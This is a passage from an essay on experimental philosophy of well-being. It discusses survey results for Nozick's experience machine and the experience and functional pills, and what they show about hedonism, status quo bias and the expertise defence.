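On this reading, the experience pill reduces the loss of authenticity without removing it. The functional pill seems to threaten authenticity less, because the user does things with her improved abilities and her feelings can still depend on how those things turn out. The acceptance rates of 29%, 53% and 89% follow the order one would expect if people cared about authenticity. The percentages alone do not confirm this interpretation, however. Participants might also consider improved abilities inauthentic, and the offers differ in how strange, risky and socially acceptable they seem. A direct test would be to ask people to rate how authentic each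 life would be and check whether those ratings predict their choices.

Hindriks told Mousa that the results fit "quite well with Nozick's intuitions" and were more or less what he and Douven had expected. This is fair as a claim about which offers people accept. Most participants refused the machine, as Nozick thought they would, and more accepted offers that kept them in the ordinary world.

It is less clear whether the results also support the view that happiness requires contact with reality. Asking someone whether she would accept a machine or a pill is different from asking whether it would make her happy. She might expect to be perfectly happy in the tank but refuse because she cares more about her family, or about the truth. Another person might refuse because she thinks a life in the tank would not count as happy, however pleasant it felt. Both would be among the 71%, but only the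 second person's answer reflects the view of happiness that Hindriks and Douven attribute to Nozick.

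## What the pill results show about hedonism: the debate since 2018

Hindriks and Douven promised participants the same pleasure from the machine as from the experience pill, yet 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. Something other than the promised pleasure must explain the gap, but the two offers differ in several ways.

| | Machine | Experience pill | Functional pill |
|---|---|---|---|
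| Delivery device | Tank and electrodes | Daily pill | Pill |
| Contact with reality | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Agency and relationships | Only the experience of acting and of having company | Real, though constant pleasure may change how a person acts | Real, perhaps improved |
| Do feelings fit events? | Perhaps, but the events are simulated | Often not | Usually |
| Break with present life | Almost total | Large in feelings, small in circumstances | Mainly in abilities |

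The pill may be worse than the machine at producing feelings that fit events. A user of the machine can be delighted because she seems to have won a prize, whereas a woman on the pill may be delighted at her mother's funeral. The vignettes don't specify such details, but if participants had cared mainly about whether feelings fit events, the pill should have been no more popular than the machine.

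### Four explanations of the rise

Some people may simply dislike strange technology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a plausible influence on refusals and suggests that the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, has made it stronger. Among 140 Americans whom Weijers asked about a machine in 2018, the odds of staying out fell by about 37% for each additional point of interest in virtual reality on a seven-point scale. This evidence is only suggestive, because Weijers tried many possible predictors without correcting for their number, and called the exercise "fishing".

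A dislike of the tank might itself come from a desire for pleasure. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people who refuse the machine are still trying to maximise their pleasure, because the desire for pleasure shapes all their other desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too strong but accepts a weaker version, in which the thought of plugging in distresses some people enough to put them off, just as fear keeps some people from dental treatment that would do them good. Swallowing a pill is less frightening than having electrodes attached to one's brain, so part of the rise in acceptance could be because the pill spares people a few unpleasant minutes.

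Status quo bias is a less obvious explanation, since every offer would change a person's life. A general reluctance to change would lower acceptance of both the machine and the pill, without explaining why more people accepted the pill. The bias explains the rise only if people resist smaller changes less, and there are good reasons to think they do. Buscicchi reviews several causes of status quo bias proposed by the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, including a stronger response to losses than to gains and a reluctance to abandon past investments. A doctor who enters the tank gives up her patients and a career she trained ten years for, but she can keep both if she takes the pill. Risk aversion, which De Brigard now mentions alongside status quo bias, would also favour the pill, because less can go wrong when a person stays at home with her family.

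Researchers could test this by reversing the pill, as De Brigard reversed the machine. They could tell participants that someone has been putting the drug in their food since birth, and ask whether they want to stop taking it. If far more people would continue than would start, status quo bias would explain many refusals of the pill. Comparing that difference with the one for the machine would show whether the bias grows with the size of the change.

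The third explanation, which Nozick would have preferred, is that people value contact with reality and the pill lets them keep it. Rowland's survey gives this some independent support, since nine in ten participants chose reality for Boris when both lives contained equal pleasure. The pill result also supports it, but the result would be the same if people cared only about their jobs and families and not about reality as such.

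The fourth explanation is that people weigh costs against benefits. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that philosophers have misunderstood how people answer questions about experience machines, and that people are calculating pay-offs and trade-offs rather than reporting intuitions about what is valuable for a person. Two people with the same values may then answer differently because they expect different gains and losses, and one person may answer differently when the offer changes.

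A simple model shows how this could work for the pill. Suppose a woman values the extra pleasure at *b*. The machine would cost her contact with reality, worth *r* to her, and disrupt her present life, which she counts as a cost of *d*. The pill would cost her feelings that fit events, worth *f*, and cause a smaller disruption, *e*. She accepts

- the machine if *b* > *r* + *d*;
- the experience pill if *b* > *f* + *e*.

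If *b* is 10, *r* is 8, *d* is 4, *f* is 4 and *e* is 1, she refuses the machine, because she would lose 12 by entering it, and takes the pill, because she would lose only 5. Suppose a man also values the pleasure at 10 but gives no weight to reality or to fitting feelings. He hates upheaval, so his *d* is 12, and his *e* is 1. He too refuses the machine and takes the pill. She values something besides pleasure, while he may be a hedonist with a strong attachment to the life he has, but we cannot tell them apart from a survey that records only their choices.

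The model also predicts that people with more to gain will accept more often. Weijers found some sign of this. Participants who had felt depressed for more of the previous week were more likely to say they should enter the machine, although this finding comes from the same exploratory analysis as the virtual reality result. Stevenson's proposal is hard to test because almost any set of answers will fit some combination of values and drawbacks. Researchers would have to measure separately what participants care about, or vary the amount of pleasure on offer and see when people change their minds.

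Stevenson also complains that the earlier experiments on the machine made participants choose between the machine and reality, without letting them say that they didn't know or how hard they found the choice. One of his reviewers replied that participants could have written a third option on the form, and that Weijers's participants could have mentioned indecision in their explanations. But few people add options to a questionnaire. If the participants in 2018 also faced a forced choice, and 30% of them were undecided about the pill and answered at random, then only 38% firmly wanted it and 32% firmly did not. If 30% were also undecided about the machine and answered at random, then 14% firmly wanted it and 56% firmly did not. The pill would still be more popular than the machine, but a majority would no longer firmly want it.

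### Why neither answer settles the matter

A person who values both pleasure and reality can refuse the machine and take the pill without contradicting herself. The 53% who accepted the pill therefore did not vote for hedonism. They agreed to add a great deal of pleasure to a life that still contained their friends, their work and the real world, which hardly anyone on either side of the debate would call a bad bargain in itself. Even accepting the machine would not make someone a hedonist. Rowland made this point about Boris, and Geist (2024) repeats it in the student essay *Is the Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*

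The fact that 47% refused the pill does not refute hedonism either. Some may have doubted that any drug could work so well for so long, or worried about becoming useless to their children. Others may have wanted their feelings to fit what happens to them. A hedonist can say that this last group is mistaken about what is good for them, but the more people share a considered preference, the more a hedonist needs to explain why they are all wrong. Still, 47% is well short of the "vast majority" on which the argument from the machine relies.

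Not all writers who cite the 2018 study are this cautious. Levesque (2025), in *Expérience de pensée et quête du bien-être*, takes the participants' reluctance to enter the machine as confirming Nozick's intuition and as supporting the idea that well-being includes more than pleasant experiences. The reluctance does confirm the intuition, but it is weaker support for that idea about well-being than it seems, because the support depends on why the participants refused.

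### Is the pill a different thought experiment?

Buscicchi thinks it is a mistake to compare the pill with the machine. Nozick asked people to choose between pleasure and reality. The pill doesn't change how they perceive the world, so in his view they are choosing between pleasure and "affective appropriateness", which means having feelings that suit the situation. To pose the pill's choice with a machine, he would offer two virtual lives with the same storyline, one in which the user's feelings suit the events and one in which she feels more pleasure than they warrant.

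He is right that the question has changed, but both questions bear on hedonism. According to a hedonist, pleasure at a funeral is as good for the mourner, while it lasts, as equal pleasure at a wedding. If feelings that suit the situation make a life better apart from the pleasure in them, hedonism is false, whether or not contact with reality also matters. The pill therefore challenges hedonism on different grounds.

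The experience pill is a weaker objection to other mental state theories than to hedonism. A mourner on the pill experiences both the funeral and her own delight, and the combination may feel different from delight at a wedding. A mental state theorist who is not a hedonist could say that this mixture is worse for her than ordinary grief. He could not draw a similar distinction between two lives that feel exactly the same, one in reality and one in a tank, so a critic who wants to reject every mental state theory still needs the experience machine.

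The best reply to Buscicchi is that comparing the offers helps identify what people object to in the machine. If only 29% had accepted the pill, as with the machine, it would have been hard to believe that the tank, or the loss of the real world, was what put most people off. More people accepted the pill, so at least one of the things it changes probably matters to many people. A fuller experiment would separate reality from fitting feelings by offering four lives: a real life with fitting feelings, a real life with constant pleasure, a virtual life with fitting feelings and a virtual life with constant pleasure. Hindriks and Douven compared ordinary life with the two kinds of constant pleasure, but answering Buscicchi's question would require comparing the two virtual lives.

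Buscicchi's second worry is that philosophers and experimenters use many different vignettes, and small changes in wording can alter people's answers. In Weijers's 2018 survey, for example, the machine vignette is set in 2062, and the participant has already tried a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than normal life. Inside, she will meet "enhanced versions" of her favourite people and have none of the health problems of ordinary life. Weijers also told participants to ignore the effects on others. In that survey, 42% accepted (95% confidence interval about 34% to 50%), compared with 29% for Hindriks and Douven's machine and 16% for Nozick's in Weijers's earlier survey.

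These three figures for a machine differ by as much as 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 24 points between the machine and the pill in 2018. The participants differed too, so wording may not explain the whole range. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute the difference between the pill's 53% and a figure from another survey to the pill. The comparison within the 2018 study is safer because Hindriks and Douven used nearly the same sentences for both offers. Buscicchi is less strict about comparisons across studies, and uses Hindriks and Douven's misery-preventing machine to interpret De Brigard's far more elaborate prison vignette.

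A replication with new participants and several wordings would help settle how large the effect is. None seems to have appeared by late 2026, and there has been little recent discussion of the pills apart from Mousa's article for the BBC.

### Would philosophers answer better?

Guido Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, gave philosophers and laypeople several versions of the experience machine to test whether trained philosophers are better at following the instructions of a thought experiment. If they are, a defender of Nozick could argue that surveys of the public are irrelevant. One sign of inconsistency was that some participants rejected the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

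Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Löhr also examined the reasons given by those who chose reality, and found that 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had ignored the stipulations or added to them. For example, one philosopher wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. Unless the groups were large, this difference is too small to show that philosophers are worse at following the stipulations, but it gives no sign that they are better.

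However, consistency is a questionable measure of skill. Someone who refuses the machine because she loves her husband, but recommends it to a stranger whose marriage she knows nothing about, has not obviously made a mistake. If Stevenson is right that people calculate trade-offs, an expert should sometimes give different answers to different versions. The data on reasons are more damaging to the defence of expertise, because philosophers and laypeople both received instructions on what to ignore. Buscicchi adds that philosophers may have a bias of their own, because they learned from textbooks that one ought to refuse.

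Geist considers another reason to set the surveys aside. On a view that the philosopher Joachim Horvath discusses, the verdict on a thought experiment rests on arguments rather than on anyone's immediate reaction. Nozick gave three such arguments, about doing things, being a certain sort of person and reaching a deeper reality. If the verdict rests on these, it doesn't matter how many people refuse the machine. The arguments apply much less to the pill, because its user still acts in the world and can still look for a deeper reality in it, though her character may suffer. Geist finds the arguments unconvincing even against the machine. A hedonist can explain the desire to do things, because people who chase pleasure directly seldom find much of it and usually get more by caring about real activities.

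### Pleasure and nothing else

Some surveys found majorities in favour of a modified machine. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Kelly Inglis (2021) argues that this does not show that many people are open to hedonism, because the machines offer much more than pleasure. They offer a rich life of experiences, perhaps with opportunities to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy, and a person could plug in for the sake of those. The same is true of the experience pill, whose user keeps every opportunity she already had.

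Inglis therefore imagined a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives them a constant high, like that of heroin, without any virtual world. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve", and only 5.3% said yes. She concludes that, as Nozick assumed, most people are not satisfied with hedonism.

Inglis's machine isolates pleasure better than the others, but her question adds new complications. In her scenario everyone is connected, so that participants would not refuse out of duty to people left outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may have had the opposite effect, because people tend to think of moral rules as applying to everyone, and a plan for all sentient beings invites a moral judgment. The word "should" also invites one. A participant might believe that every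 user would have a wonderful life and still have to answer no, because she thinks humanity should not end its history this way. Others may have imagined, contrary to the description, that a constant high would become boring, or been disgusted by the comparison with heroin.

Researchers would learn more by describing one person connected to such a machine, with nobody depending on her, and asking how good her life is for her. Until someone does this, the gap between 5.3% and the pill's 53% has no clear meaning, because the participants, the question and the number of users all changed along with the offer.

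### Virtual worlds that people already use

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard adds to his case against Nozick with evidence from Second Life, an online virtual world where people find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. Its users have actually chosen to spend time there, so nobody has to guess how they would respond to an imaginary offer, and Smith's complaint about calm students in lecture halls does not apply.

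But Second Life resembles the experience pill more than it resembles Nozick's tank. Its users know where they are and can log out. The friends they make there are real people at other computers, and their conversations really take place, even if the café around them does not exist. Their enthusiasm shows that people can do without physical surroundings for a while and can care deeply about what happens in a simulated place, but not that they would be content if their friends were simulated too and they could never find out.
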